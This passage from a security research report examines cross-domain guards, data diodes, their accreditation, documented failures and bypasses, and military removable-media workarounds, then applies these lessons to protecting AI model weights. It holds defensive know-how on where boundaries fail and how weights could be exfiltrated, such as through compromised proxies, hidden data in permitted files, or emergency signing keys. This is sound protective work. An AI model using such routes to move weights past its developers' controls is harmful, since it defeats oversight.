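AFRL's fact sheet *X-ARBITOR* (2021) describes how the guard follows some of these principles. The guard can connect up to 22 security domains, with a separate filtering policy for each data flow. It breaks a complex file into its parts, such as an image inside a spreadsheet inside a presentation, to filter each one. The policy that directs files through the filters is digitally signed. An intruder who edited the policy to skip a filter could not produce a matching signature without the key.

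X-ARBITOR also uses SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts each program to the files and connections its policy allows. If a malicious document took over the PDF filter, SELinux should still prevent the filter from opening a network connection. This limits the damage from one compromised part, but a flaw in the core of the operating system could remove all the restrictions. Even then, a diode would stop data from flowing backward across a link. Owl says that cross-domain solutions typically use a diode to separate the two sides, but AFRL's fact sheet does not mention one. Adam lists a separate NSA document on one-way taps and diodes, but the public descriptions do not specify when Raise the Bar requires such hardware.

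The latest version that Adam and the Army cite is 4.1, dated July 11, 2022. Both wrote in 2024, and Adam says the NSA updates the requirements annually, so a later version may now be in force. The full text is on a government network that requires an official identity card. For the list of approved products, the Army directs its staff to SIPRNet, a network classified Secret. Outsiders therefore rely largely on summaries from vendors and officials.

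### X-ARBITOR's year in the laboratory

ASDNews' *Peraton Awarded $66M USAF Cross Domain Technology Follow-on* (December 2018) reported a five-year, $66 million contract for Peraton to support ISSE and improve X-ARBITOR. The total covered both products, so it does not show what X-ARBITOR cost. Adam estimates that a new cross-domain product takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. He advises agencies to buy or modify an existing product whenever they can.

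In April 2019, Peraton (2019) expected the laboratory assessment of X-ARBITOR to begin that year, but it began in 2020. On September 10, 2020, Peraton's *X-ARBITOR Cross Domain Solution Enters LBSA Testing Phase* (2020) forecast that testing would end around January 2021. Peraton's *X-ARBITOR Cross Domain Solution Listed on NCDSMO Baseline* (2021) announced success on August 25, 2021. The process had taken almost a year instead of about four months.

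Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* says the laboratory assessment takes six to nine months, and that the design work and paperwork beforehand usually take longer. Peraton's dates do not show how much of X-ARBITOR's year was spent on testing, fixing faults or waiting for the listing. X-ARBITOR may also have had an easier path than most products. AFRL's announcement of the listing, *X-ARBITOR*, says the NSA included the product's design in Raise the Bar as one of a limited number of acceptable patterns, and a vendor with an unfamiliar design would probably have more to explain.

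Laboratory testing starts with a request. The testers decide on the scope and cost, review the documents and visit the developer, who then delivers the product and trains them to use it. A full assessment covers every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. According to Owl, the testers also try to break into the product, and the sponsoring agency often pays their fees. The testers give the product a technical risk rating, which officials later consider alongside the sensitivity of the data and the risk from the network on the other side.

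A product that passes can join the baseline list if its sponsor confirms funding to support it throughout its life. The listing may come slightly later than the test result. When Owl's XD Vision passed, Intelligence Community News' *Owl Cyber Defense XD Vision earns NCDSMO certification* reported that the company expected the listing within weeks. Defense organizations must normally choose from this list, but a listing does not permit them to connect the product.

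### Permission to connect

The *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* explains how to get that permission. The guide comes from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the military's shared networks. The route from design to use involves several decision-makers.

| Stage | Who decides | Published timing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | The NSA's management office sets the requirements and reviews the design | At least two to five years to build a new product |
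| Laboratory assessment and listing | The management office, using an approved laboratory's results | Six to nine months of testing; almost a year for X-ARBITOR |
| Need for a guard at a particular site | A military working group, or a more senior risk committee | Boards meet monthly and require papers 14 days ahead |
| Site assessment | The working group or committee permits the test; the organization's cross-domain support office reviews the results | Usually two weeks within a 90-day window |
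| Live use | The working group or committee approves the connection; the system's authorizing official accepts the risk of operating it | Up to three years, usually with a new authorization letter each year |

The system's owner first states what data has to move and why. A colonel or civilian of similar rank who controls the necessary funds signs the request. The owner's support office then checks whether an existing shared service could meet the need. In October 2018, the Defense Department suspended new guards for individual connections, with exceptions such as tactical systems. An owner who rejects a suitable shared service may need an exemption signed by a general, an admiral or a senior civilian official.

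Joining a shared service can be much quicker, because the department requires no further approval if the new customer's data fits the existing one and the guard's configuration does not change. DISA describes one such service, built on Amazon's technology, that moves data between unclassified and classified systems for developing software.

If a site needs its own X-ARBITOR, a technical advisory board reviews the risk and makes a recommendation to the Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group. DoD Cyber Exchange calls this group the "community jury" for risks to the military's networks. The working group refers cases beyond its authority to the Information Security Risk Management Committee. For an urgent mission, the working group's chair can grant an interim authorization within 24 to 48 hours, before the full review.

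The site test can find problems that a laboratory test cannot, such as the wrong rules loaded onto an otherwise sound guard or an old cable that bypasses it. The support office compares the results with the test plan, and DISA issues the authorization letter if the required approvals and documents are in order. The Army also requires one official to authorize operating the guard and another to authorize connecting it, and forbids owners to buy the equipment before the department has approved the request.

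Approval for one pair of networks does not extend to another. Everfox's *Compliance and Accreditations* dates the approval of the company's High Speed Guard to 2001 for connections between the Top Secret network JWICS and SIPRNet, and to 2013 for connections between SIPRNet and the unclassified NIPRNet. AFRL and Peraton announced that sites could choose X-ARBITOR for both kinds of connection, but their announcements do not give a date for its first live use.

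### Patches and retirement

Adam warns that a guard needs patches for as long as it runs. But a patch can introduce a flaw, so DISA requires owners to submit patches and upgrades for approval as new requests, except for patches that the advisory board considers minor. The laboratory can save time by testing only what has changed since the last assessment. Even so, an owner may have to keep running a guard with a known flaw while waiting for permission to fix it.

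Old products move to what NIST's *cross domain sunset list* defines as a list of solutions that agencies can no longer newly deploy and must replace within a set period. The Defense Department's policy gives four reasons for moving a product there:

- Some of its components have reached the end of their life and lost support.
- A newer version or an important security change has replaced it.
- It no longer meets a need.
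- It has serious security problems, and the risk committee has agreed that it needs immediate removal or replacement.

An owner who wants to keep using a product after its sunset date must request an exception, normally at least a year ahead, and submit a plan for replacing it. Some risks require faster action. For example, the Army's policy cites a 2023 emergency directive on reducing the risk of cross-domain solutions for networks accessible from the internet.

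### What a Common Criteria certificate proves

Common Criteria evaluations start from a document called a security target. The vendor uses it to state which part of the product the evaluation covers, what threats that part faces, how it counters them, and what the buyer must do to keep it secure. A laboratory checks these claims, and a national authority issues the certificate.

The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) indicate how thorough the evaluation was. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product works as described. By EAL4, they also examine its detailed design and source code. EAL5 and EAL6 require increasingly rigorous, semiformal descriptions of the design, and EAL7 adds formal methods, including mathematical proof. A plus sign means the evaluation included requirements beyond those of the stated level.

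A diode is a good candidate for EAL7 because it has few parts and only one simple claim to verify, that data cannot flow backward. A guard that reads Office files contains far more code and has many more ways to fail. Everfox lists its Data Guard at EAL4+, but the lower rating does not show that the guard would protect a network less well than an EAL7 diode, because the two certificates cover different claims. The diode's certificate does not cover whether a document is safe to release.

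The certificate may also exclude the diode's proxies, as Arbit's does, and it can't show that a buyer has installed the diode correctly. An EAL7 diode installed backward would still work as certified, but it would send data in the wrong direction.

The US government uses Common Criteria for parts of a cross-domain solution, but not as a substitute for the NSA's assessment. For example, X-ARBITOR runs on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which has had its own evaluation. Adam says commercial or Common Criteria testing is enough for a firewall, but a cross-domain solution needs special government testing. An advantage of the NSA's tests is that the government sets the requirements and examines the finished installation. Common Criteria security targets, however, are usually public, so a buyer can see what the evaluators left out.

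### The British and Australian approaches

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes design principles for cross-domain solutions and a pattern for importing data safely. In this pattern, one component converts a complex file into a simpler format, a one-way link carries it across, and a second component checks it before delivery. The organization that owns the system remains responsible for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

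The Australian Signals Directorate has a more direct role. In its public Information Security Manual, the agency tells government organizations to consult it when planning a cross-domain solution and to follow its directions. It also calls for a high assurance evaluation of diodes that protect Secret or Top Secret networks. A private company can use both countries' guidance without a government contract, but following it does not earn the company government approval.

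### What an AI company can use

Raise the Bar does not apply to an AI company's commercial network, and the company has no automatic right to see the requirements. To get a new design onto the baseline list through the Defense Department, the company would need a military organization as a sponsor. A company that supplies models to the military might find one, but the boards would judge the risk to military networks, not whether the company's weights were safe.

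Buying an approved product is easier. Owl Cyber Defense's *XD Bridge ST* describes a diode-based system that has passed the US laboratory assessment and that the company also offers to critical infrastructure operators. A private buyer would benefit from that testing but would need new tests for any filters written for AI traffic, and would have to arrange its own site assessment. Owl sells security assessments of whole systems, but a company buying Owl's guard would do better to hire someone else to test it.

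An AI company can also use the NIST controls and the NSA's public *CSfC Components List*, which covers commercial equipment for protecting classified data, evaluated against government-approved profiles. The NSA's *Archived Components List* includes categories such as VPN gateways and disk encryption, and gives users two years to replace products removed from the main list. Such equipment could protect the connections and storage around an AI cluster, but it would not control which model outputs are released.

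A company could copy parts of the military process without needing government approval. It could require someone other than the product team to authorize each connection, and make that authorization expire. The Defense Department can approve one configuration and a maximum number of copies, each of which must have the same hardware, software, filters and data flows. An AI company could do the same for identical data centers, while still checking each site for unauthorized connections.

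An AI company would need its own tests for weights, because the government process rates the harm from releasing classified information. Testers could place a file of random data inside the network, give a team the access of a malicious insider, and measure how much of the file the team could get out each day. Using random data would avoid putting real weights at risk.

Laboratory approval also does not guarantee that a guard is fast enough for a data center. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* warns that the more complex designs will affect cost and performance, and that some vendors will leave the market. Peraton advertises support for more than a hundred file types in X-ARBITOR, but neither its announcements nor AFRL's fact sheet gives a transfer rate. If a cluster imported 100 terabytes of training data a day, the guard would have to inspect and transfer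 files at more than 9 gigabits per second around the clock.

A certificate cannot prevent people from misusing a data flow that the rules allow. A site assessment checks that the guard works as approved, and an annual review checks that its configuration has not changed. An employee could still hide pieces of the weights in permitted files, so the company would also need to limit the total amount of data leaving the network.

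## Where guards and diode deployments have failed

An attacker could try to get past a data diode by sending data backward through its hardware, taking over the software on either side, or finding another route between the networks. There appears to be no public case of anyone sending data backward through the hardware. Diode software from three makers has had published flaws, but there seems to be no record of an attack that used them. The agencies that reported the one documented attack on comparable software didn't name the product or call it a diode. Attackers have also found ways around network boundaries, but the boundaries in the documented cases were firewalls or air gaps.

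### The one-way hardware

A diode's optics give an attacker little to exploit. In *Arbit Data Diode Security Target*, Hoffmann and Pedersen (2016) assume that highly capable attackers may control the machines on both sides of the diode's circuit board and try to send data backward through it.

The vendor's claim also applies only if the installer knows how to prevent signals from leaking and nobody interferes with the board by mechanical, electrical, optical or other physical means. An insider could add a return fiber without disproving the claim, so the buyer has to lock up the equipment and inspect it.

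US nuclear plants have long used data diodes, and no one appears to have publicly reported a defeat of one of them. Jim Beardsley, then head of the NRC's cybersecurity branch, told a safety committee that every operator had chosen a diode to separate critical systems from the site's administrative network (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2021). The operators had fully implemented their cybersecurity programs by the end of 2017.

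### Flaws in diode software

On July 13, 2022, Ianis Bernard of NATO reported three problems in the software that accompanies the Fox DataDiode. Fox-IT's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) describes them:

- A path traversal flaw, in which the software accepts a file path that leads outside the intended folder. It mattered only if the customer had enabled file transfers.
- A flaw that let a malformed packet crash the receiving side by making the software divide by zero.
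- An outdated network-monitoring library, although Fox-IT reported no way to exploit it in this product.

Fox-IT fixed all three in version 3.4.4 by August 26. The company says this took less than a month, but the dates it gives are more than six weeks apart.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023) describes a more serious risk from the path traversal flaw than Fox-IT does. A remote attacker could write any file to the receiving server and then run code there, without a user having to open a file. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. In January 2025, an assessment in OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023) listed exploitation as "none". The US entry appeared nine months after the fix, so customers who relied on it learned of the flaw late.

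Fox-IT says that no data could have leaked in any scenario. This is consistent with the US entry, because code on the receiving server still cannot send data back through the diode. But Fox-IT's claim would not hold for a network that had another way for data to leave.

The crash could also cause silent data loss, because the sending proxy could keep acknowledging files.

DataDiodeX, made by DataFlowX, also had a path traversal flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) dates the disclosure to September 6, 2024, and rates the severity at 7.5. The flaw affected versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.1.7. The entry shows that customers needed a newer version, but not which side of the diode was at risk or what an attacker could do there. NVD's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) marks its link to the Turkish government's advisory as broken.

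In an advisory dated May 9, Arbit (2022) disclosed several flaws in a programming interface on the sending server. The flaws could give an attacker full control of that server if the customer had set up what Arbit calls a vault service. Arbit released updates and told customers who could not install them to disable their vault services. It said the flaws did not affect the diode's one-way data flow, because the hardware enforces it.

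### What a compromised proxy can do

The consequences of a compromised proxy depend on which way the diode points.

| | Attacker controls the sending proxy | Attacker controls the receiving proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Import diode | He is outside the protected network. He can read, alter, forge or discard incoming data, and try to attack the receiving proxy. Nothing comes back to him over the diode. | His code is inside the protected network. It can alter imported data and attack other machines, but cannot send anything out over the diode. |
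| Export diode | His code is inside the protected network. It can falsify readings, attack other machines and send out whatever it collects, but cannot receive new instructions over the diode. | He is outside the protected network. He can read or falsify the exported copy but cannot reach the originals over the diode. |

The Fox flaw was therefore most dangerous on an import diode, where an attacker on the low side could have used it to run code inside the protected network. On an export diode, it would have affected the server outside the plant, and an attacker would have needed access to the plant's side to exploit it.

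The Arbit flaw was most dangerous on an export diode, because the sending server is inside the protected network. An attacker would still have needed to reach that server, but after taking control of it, they could have sent stolen data out through the diode. On an import diode, the attacker would have gained control of a server on the less sensitive network and of what it sent into the protected one.

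OPSWAT's *Can AI-Enabled Malware Bypass Data Diodes?* argues that even AI-driven malware needs two-way contact and feedback, which a diode removes. But malware that can choose its own next step could learn from how nearby machines respond, without contacting anyone outside. An import diode would still stop stolen data from leaving, though it would be less effective against sabotage.

### Guard filters and parsers

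A guard has to interpret the files it inspects, so a flaw in its parser could let a harmful file take over the guard or pass as harmless. There appears to be no dated public report of such a flaw in a named military guard. The published criticism is about design. Cliche and colleagues describe several weaknesses, partly to argue for their own hardware validator.

Inspecting contents takes time, so some systems do it after a transfer or check only some packets. One experimental hardware filter inspected a packet's contents only if its header had failed a check, so a harmful file in packets with valid headers would have passed without inspection.

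Cliche and colleagues also criticize systems that run two security domains as separate virtual machines on one computer. Malware in one virtual machine might take over the other by abusing its privileges. It might also hide data in packets whose addresses and ports pass every check.

The paper's validator has a passthrough mode, which copies data without checking it and served as a comparison in the tests. If an operator left this mode on by mistake, the link would appear to work normally while filtering nothing. Testing the installed link with a deliberately invalid file would reveal the error.

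Guards are complex, so the absence of published flaws probably reflects secrecy more than quality. Developers and government testers have little reason to publicize weaknesses in equipment that protects classified networks.

### Harmful data in the permitted direction

In March 2023, North Korean attackers got malware into an organization's internal network through a product that connected that network to the internet. South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describe the attack in *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), where they call the product a "network-linked system".

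The attackers planted malicious code in an article on a news site. The code infected an internet-connected computer that had a vulnerable version of MagicLine4NX, a security authentication program. From there, they exploited a zero-day in the network-linked system to reach its internet-side server. They then used the system's normal synchronization function to spread malware to its internal-network server, and infected a computer on that network.

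The malware tried to contact its operators through the same system, but the product's security policy blocked it. NIS and NCSC said large amounts of internal information could otherwise have leaked. They advised organizations to update MagicLine4NX, restrict access to the network-linked system's administration page and look for unauthorized services or communications.

The malware arrived as synchronized data moving in the permitted direction, so an import diode would probably have let it in too. But the diode would have blocked the outgoing message in hardware. In the actual attack, the organization depended on a software policy to block the message, in a product the attackers had already exploited. The policy worked, but a more thorough compromise might have disabled it.

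The same advisory describes an attack on 3CX, which makes business phone software. Attackers broke into the company's network and added malicious code to its desktop application. 3CX then distributed the application through its normal channels with a valid signature, so a guard that checked only the signature would have let it through. The code also waited at least seven days before acting, so a shorter trial on an isolated machine might have missed it.

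Security software quickly detected the malicious code in the 3CX update, which limited the damage, and 3CX advised affected customers to uninstall the application. An import diode would have stopped the code from downloading its next stage from the internet, but an attacker who knew about the diode could have put every stage in the original file.

### Routes around the boundary

A forgotten connection exposed South Korea's military networks to a breach in 2016. The military kept its internal network separate from the internet, but one computer was connected to both, according to Business Insider. The connector linking them should have been removed after maintenance. The attackers had reportedly compromised a South Korean security company whose software the military used.

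Arab Times reported that the malware used against South Korean government computers in 2016 infected 3,200 machines, 700 of them linked to the internal network. The defense minister's computer was also affected. In October 2017, officials confirmed that North Korea had taken more than 200 gigabytes of data, including war plans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*. Two hundred gigabytes is twice the size of the smallest useful copy of a one-terabyte model, going by RAND's advice.

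No diode appears in these accounts, so the breach counts as a bypass of an air gap. The connector would also have bypassed a diode, just as the consultant's line bypassed the firewall at Davis-Besse. Removing the connector after the maintenance work would have closed this route.

NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023) gives examples of similar mistakes at nuclear plants. In one, a critical device that should be isolated or behind a diode turns out to have a wired or wireless connection to a less secure network. In another, staff switch off a security control for maintenance and forget to restore it. The NRC based many of the examples on actual events or discussions with operators but doesn't identify which ones, so they show what kinds of error worry the regulator but not how often each occurs.

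A shared management network could create another way around a diode, although there seems to be no dated public case of this. If administrators monitor and update the proxies on both sides from one console, malware may be able to cross through it in either direction. Separate consoles avoid this, but administrators have to do the same work twice.

Boundary devices also need protection. In *Lessons Learned During Milestones 1-7 Cybersecurity Inspections of Nuclear Power Plants*, Lawson-Jenkins says operators should consider whether an attacker could use one to get in.

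### What stays out of the public record

The reporting rules for US nuclear plants leave out many small failures. If an operator finds an unauthorized connection and signs of malware, it must notify the NRC within four hours. If staff forget to restore a disabled control but nobody exploits the mistake, the operator only has to record it in the plant's own system within 24 hours. Operators also don't have to send a four-hour notice about an outside attack if the boundary stops it before it affects a critical device. Public notices therefore omit many of a diode's successes as well as many installation errors.

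The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) says inspectors have found hundreds of performance deficiencies in two rounds of cybersecurity inspections since 2022. Two rounds at 55 plants would be 110 inspections, so even 200 deficiencies would average almost two per inspection. But the inspections cover many other safeguards and the results give little detail beyond totals, so they cannot be used to estimate how often diodes fail.

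The NRC reported 64 findings from all its security inspections in 2025, 48 percent fewer than in 2024. It did not publish the details. The NRC reduced its cybersecurity inspections to the minimum necessary level from July 2025, according to its Office of the Inspector General, so the drop in findings does not necessarily mean that plants became more secure.

Operators of classified networks disclose even less. In December 2016, South Korean investigators said the attackers had not stolen the information on the affected server, according to Arab Times. The public learned about the theft of the 200 gigabytes ten months later. Other governments may have had diode or guard failures that they never disclosed, so we cannot infer a failure rate from the absence of public cases.

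### Are diodes impossible to bypass?

OPSWAT claims that malware cannot bypass a diode "without bypassing physics itself", provided that the data path is physically one-way and the receiving network is properly segmented. Beardsley made a narrower claim when he told the NRC's committee that the "laws of physics" prevented data from moving inward over the network at that point. The public record supports Beardsley's claim about a single link, but not the broader claim that an attacker cannot get data past a diode, because OPSWAT's segmentation condition excludes some of the most likely ways to do so.

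Two of OPSWAT's other claims are wrong or too broad. It says the boundary its product enforces is "not subject to patch cycles". This may be true of the optics, but Fox-IT and Arbit both had to patch the software around their diodes, and OPSWAT's own evaluated design includes two Linux appliances. OPSWAT also says malware inside an industrial network has no outbound route, but the diode it has just described sends data out of that network, so malware that takes over the sending proxy could use the diode as its route.

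OPSWAT calls temporary two-way links, unprotected side connections and poor segmentation "architectural, preventable issues, not diode failures". This is fair, since a manufacturer cannot stop a customer from plugging in a second cable. But an attacker gains the same access whoever is at fault, so the buyer still has to look for these routes. The distinction also does not excuse flaws in the proxies, which vendors sell as part of the product.

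A better reply for the vendors is that a compromised proxy, unlike a compromised firewall, does not let an attacker reverse the link. The attacker would have to find or create another route, which gives defenders another chance to stop him. "Virtually impossible to bypass" therefore reasonably describes the hardware in a sealed, correctly installed link, but not the whole installation.

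## Transfer delays and workarounds on military networks

When an approved transfer route is slow or missing, staff on classified networks often carry data by hand. Since 2008, the US Department of Defense has tried to control this by restricting removable media such as flash drives and discs. It banned flash drives that year to keep out malware, then relaxed the ban after 15 months. Later in 2010, to prevent leaks, it stopped most computers on its Secret network from writing to removable media, but exempted about one in eight.

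### The 2008 ban on flash drives

In the fall of 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread through US military networks on thumb drives and other removable media. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, later wrote that the outbreak began when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. He said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that the code reached both classified and unclassified systems.

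Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that some of the people who cleaned up the worm doubted it was a foreign spy attack. The worm was a variant of an older one that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk, and one officer said it was never clear who was behind it. The cleanup still took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton of US Strategic Command said he asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

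The Agent.btz worm could open a backdoor and send data to a remote server. But the military's Secret and Top Secret networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, had very few connections to the internet, so a copy of the worm there might have been unable to reach that server. An import diode gives similar protection by blocking outbound traffic. Data could also have left on drives that staff carried back to unclassified computers, and in 2010 it was still unclear how much information had escaped, if any.

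Strategic Command banned flash media in November 2008. Troops depended on the drives to move data where bandwidth was scarce (Shachtman, 2010, *Hackers, Troops Rejoice*), and users reportedly pushed hard for repeal (Dark Reading, *Defense Agencies Drop Ban On Portable Storage Devices*). The command allowed limited use again on February 12, 2010. Its deputy commander, Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, said this was "not a return to 'business as usual'" (Garamone, 2010, *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*) and that the drives were limited to "mission-essential operations" (FCW, 2010, *DOD details strict flash drive rules*). The Air Force kept its own ban while it wrote detailed rules (Hoggatt, 2010, *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*).

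### Manning's backup discs

In December 2009, while the flash ban was still in force, Chelsea Manning (then known as Bradley), an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, began saving large sets of classified reports to rewritable discs. Manning (2013) told a military court in *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* that her training had taught her to make backups because field computers were unreliable. The connection to SIPRNet was also slow and sometimes failed.

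At first she saved only incident reports from around her unit's area. Then she decided it would be easier to save every incident report in the Iraq and Afghanistan databases. Each set took about a week to download while she did other work. To shrink the files, she downloaded a free compression program through NIPRNet, the unclassified network, and carried it to her Secret laptop on a disc. All the reports then fit on a single disc, which she labeled and kept in the open.

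Joshua Ehresman, the warrant officer responsible for the section's intelligence products, supported much of this account in his testimony, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's unofficial transcript, *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013). He said that downloading one item took between 20 minutes and five hours, and that Manning's computer crashed at least daily. Some products were too large to email, so analysts used discs to move them between computers or give them to Iraqi partners. The section allowed this and had no rules about what an analyst could copy.

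Ehresman testified for the defense, but the Pentagon's own reviews also found that units in the field had an "over-reliance" on removable media. Takai and Ferguson (2011) reported this to a Senate committee in *Joint Statement for the Record*.

It is unclear whether the flash ban was meant to cover discs. Shachtman lists CDs among the banned media, but the U.S. Army's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* uses "flash media" to mean memory sticks, thumb drives and camera cards. Either the ban did not cover the discs that Manning's section used, or the section did not apply the ban.

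WikiLeaks began publishing classified US military documents from the Afghan war in July 2010, followed by 400,000 Iraq reports in October and the first State Department cables in November. According to eWeek, Manning said in online chats that she had copied files from SIPRNet to a disc marked as Lady Gaga music. Analysts in her office burned discs every day, so one more would not have stood out.

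### The 2010 order and the machines it exempted

On November 27, 2010, US Cyber Command ordered military organizations to disable writing to removable media on all SIPRNet machines by default. Unauthorized transfers "routinely occur on classified networks using removable media", according to the U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *ITA Notification* (2010). On December 8, the agency disabled writing on the systems it managed. Only its executive director could approve exceptions, case by case, for named people and machines with a critical need. CBS News reported that the Air Force suspended all transfers from SIPRNet on removable media.

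A computer that can read discs but not write to them works like an import diode, except that software usually enforces the restriction. The department preferred its Host Based Security System (HBSS), which can block a computer's drives and report attempts to write to them. Where HBSS was not yet running, staff deleted the disc-burning software, changed the computer's settings or removed the drive. An intruder might reverse a software setting but could not reinstall a removed drive.

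On March 10, 2011, Takai and Ferguson told the Senate committee that the department had finished disabling writing on all SIPRNet machines except "about 12%", which kept it for operational reasons. A news report reposted by Vulners put the total at some 220,000 computers, so roughly 26,000 could still write, an average of 13 at each of SIPRNet's about 2,000 locations. According to Takai and Ferguson, these machines were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that required two people. HBSS also reported each write in real time.

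A Pentagon memo called the disabling of drives a "temporary technical solution", according to eWeek. More than 15 years later, the order is still in use. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a June inspection checklist, includes a check that SIPRNet machines comply with it. Department of the Air Force's *Computer Security* (2024) requires units to disable writing on NIPRNet as well. No recent public figure appears to exist for how many machines are exempt.

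### How staff move a file today

The person who moves files between networks is often called a data transfer agent. Procedures differ between organizations, but their rules and forms suggest that a transfer from SIPRNet to a less classified network usually goes roughly as follows.

1. A manager nominates the agent, who takes training and accepts responsibility in writing. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020), used by defense contractors, the manager also promises to order transfers to unclassified systems "only when absolutely necessary".
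2. The official who accepts the system's security risks approves the agent by name, and a security manager keeps the list.
3. Someone who needs a file asks for it in writing. The Pentagon's form, WHS's *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011), asks for the mission reason and the effect of a refusal. The requester, a supervisor and the transfer agent all sign it.
4. Staff review the file for release and scan the media. For flash drives, the contractor rules specify a file-cleaning tool from the NSA.
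5. The agent copies the file on a machine that can write, with a second person present where local rules require it.
6. The agent records the transfer. Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* calls for the time, subject, file type and size, the names of the agent and the recipient, and the computer's name and serial number.

A dishonest agent could falsify the logbook, but HBSS separately records each write. Comparing the two records would reveal a transfer the agent left out.

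The Air Force also tries to stop exemptions from outlasting the need for them. Commanders review approved exemptions, and security managers ask for these to be removed when people change jobs. However, the official who grants a waiver may be the squadron commander whose unit needs it. The inspection checklist covers fixed facilities in combat zones, which would probably include an office like Manning's. It exempts urgent, short-term operations where such facilities do not yet exist or cannot be used.

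### What the delay costs

No one appears to have published measurements of how long an approved manual transfer usually takes. Ehresman's figure of up to five hours is for a poor field network and excludes review time. The Pentagon's form requires three signatures, so one absent supervisor can delay a transfer.

A permanent connection takes much longer to approve. A unit that just misses the deadline for one of the military boards' monthly meetings waits about six weeks for a hearing.

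In June 2025, DISA said that its shared service for software developers would be faster than "cumbersome" hand-carrying methods, such as burning CDs, but did not say by how much. The same year, the Army issued a force-wide policy on using cross-domain solutions as a service (*Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*, 2025).

Carrying files by hand does not necessarily break the rules. In *Birds of a Feather* (2022), Bachicha, who leads work on cross-domain transfer at Sandia, lists it alongside data diodes as a way to move data between networks. Another manual method, known as swivel-chair transfer, is to read text from one terminal and retype it on another. At 40 words a minute, retyping one megabyte takes almost 70 hours. This is tolerable for a short message but far too slow for transferring software or stealing model weights.

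### Do delays create the weakest path?

The military's experience suggests an argument against strict transfer rules:

1. The approved route is too slow for some of the work.
2. People whose work suffers obtain exceptions or improvise.
3. These other routes have weaker checks than the approved one.
4. A thief uses the route with the weakest checks.

If all four are true, a rule that slows work enough can make a network less secure.

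There is good evidence that security rules that slow work lead to exceptions. Strategic Command relaxed the ban on flash media after 15 months, and the ban on writing to removable media exempted 26,000 machines. But the delays in Manning's section came mainly from crashing laptops and a poor network, not from a slow guard between two networks. A faster guard might have removed the need to share files with Iraqi partners on disc, but analysts would still have burned backups.

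Exceptions do not always have weaker checks. In 2009, Manning's section let analysts burn discs with no rules about what they copied. By 2011, HBSS was reporting each write on an exempt machine, and some of those machines required two people. Someone copying files on one of them was probably easier to catch than an analyst in Manning's office had been. But there were many exempt machines, so supervisors still had to pick out one suspicious transfer among many legitimate ones.

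A thief also does not always need a workaround. Agent.btz arrived before the ban on flash media, and Manning used a disc burner that her section allowed. Takai and Ferguson said that a major factor in the leak was the large amount of data accessible "with little or no access controls". An analyst who could open only the reports needed for her job would have had much less to copy.

Edward Snowden's case also fits the argument poorly. According to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *DOD, in 2015, after Next Big Leak* (2013), US officials said in June 2013 that he had used a thumb drive to take documents from an NSA facility in Hawaii, although the agency supposedly barred such devices. The blog presents the case as part of a cycle in which each incident leads to a new ban, but nothing in its account suggests that the drive worked because the approved route was slow.

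These cases support a narrower claim, that delay helps explain why an office has a working disc burner but not why someone misuses it. No public study appears to compare losses at sites with fast and slow transfer procedures, so the security benefit of a faster route is unknown.

### Pressure points for an AI developer

An AI company would probably face these delays more often than a military office, because its engineers change code and move large files all day. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues aim to be sensitive to competitive pressure and "the need to maintain speed of innovation", and they concede that some of their requirements depart significantly from standard practice.

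Urgent code fixes are one likely source of exceptions. The draft allows code to run in the weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, only after testing and signing. Suppose a bug stops a training run at night on 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Waiting eight hours for the people who sign code would cost $160,000. A manager might be tempted to give one engineer an emergency signing key, and a thief would then need only that engineer's cooperation or a copy of the key. The engineer might also ask to copy the failed machine's memory to another network for diagnosis, and that copy could contain weights.

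The company could prepare for this by keeping two authorized signers on call and agreeing on a shorter set of emergency tests. An emergency approval could expire after a day unless the code passed the full tests.

Under the draft, transfers too big for the enclave's outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. If two sites each sent the other one drive a day, couriers would carry 730 drives a year. Staff who handle drives every day may start to skip steps, for example by having one person sign for both halves of a two-person check. They may also ask for a temporary increase in the outbound limit, which would weaken the main protection against theft over the network.

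A terabyte would fill more than 1,400 CDs but fits on one portable drive, so a single missed check could be enough to lose the weights. Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief cannot also get the key, so couriers should not have access to the key.

Screening incoming data could also lead to workarounds. Under the draft, external data stays in a separate staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review. A researcher who needs a dataset that afternoon might ask to exempt a familiar supplier, or bring the files in by a route meant for software. Manning's compression program got onto a Secret laptop in a similarly informal way.

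The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to switch on this level of security within six months of deciding to. A company could use some of that time to test the new transfer rules while the old routes still work, recording how long people wait and which exceptions they request. It could then speed up the approved routes that prompt the most exception requests before it closes the old ones.

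## RAND's secure inference data center

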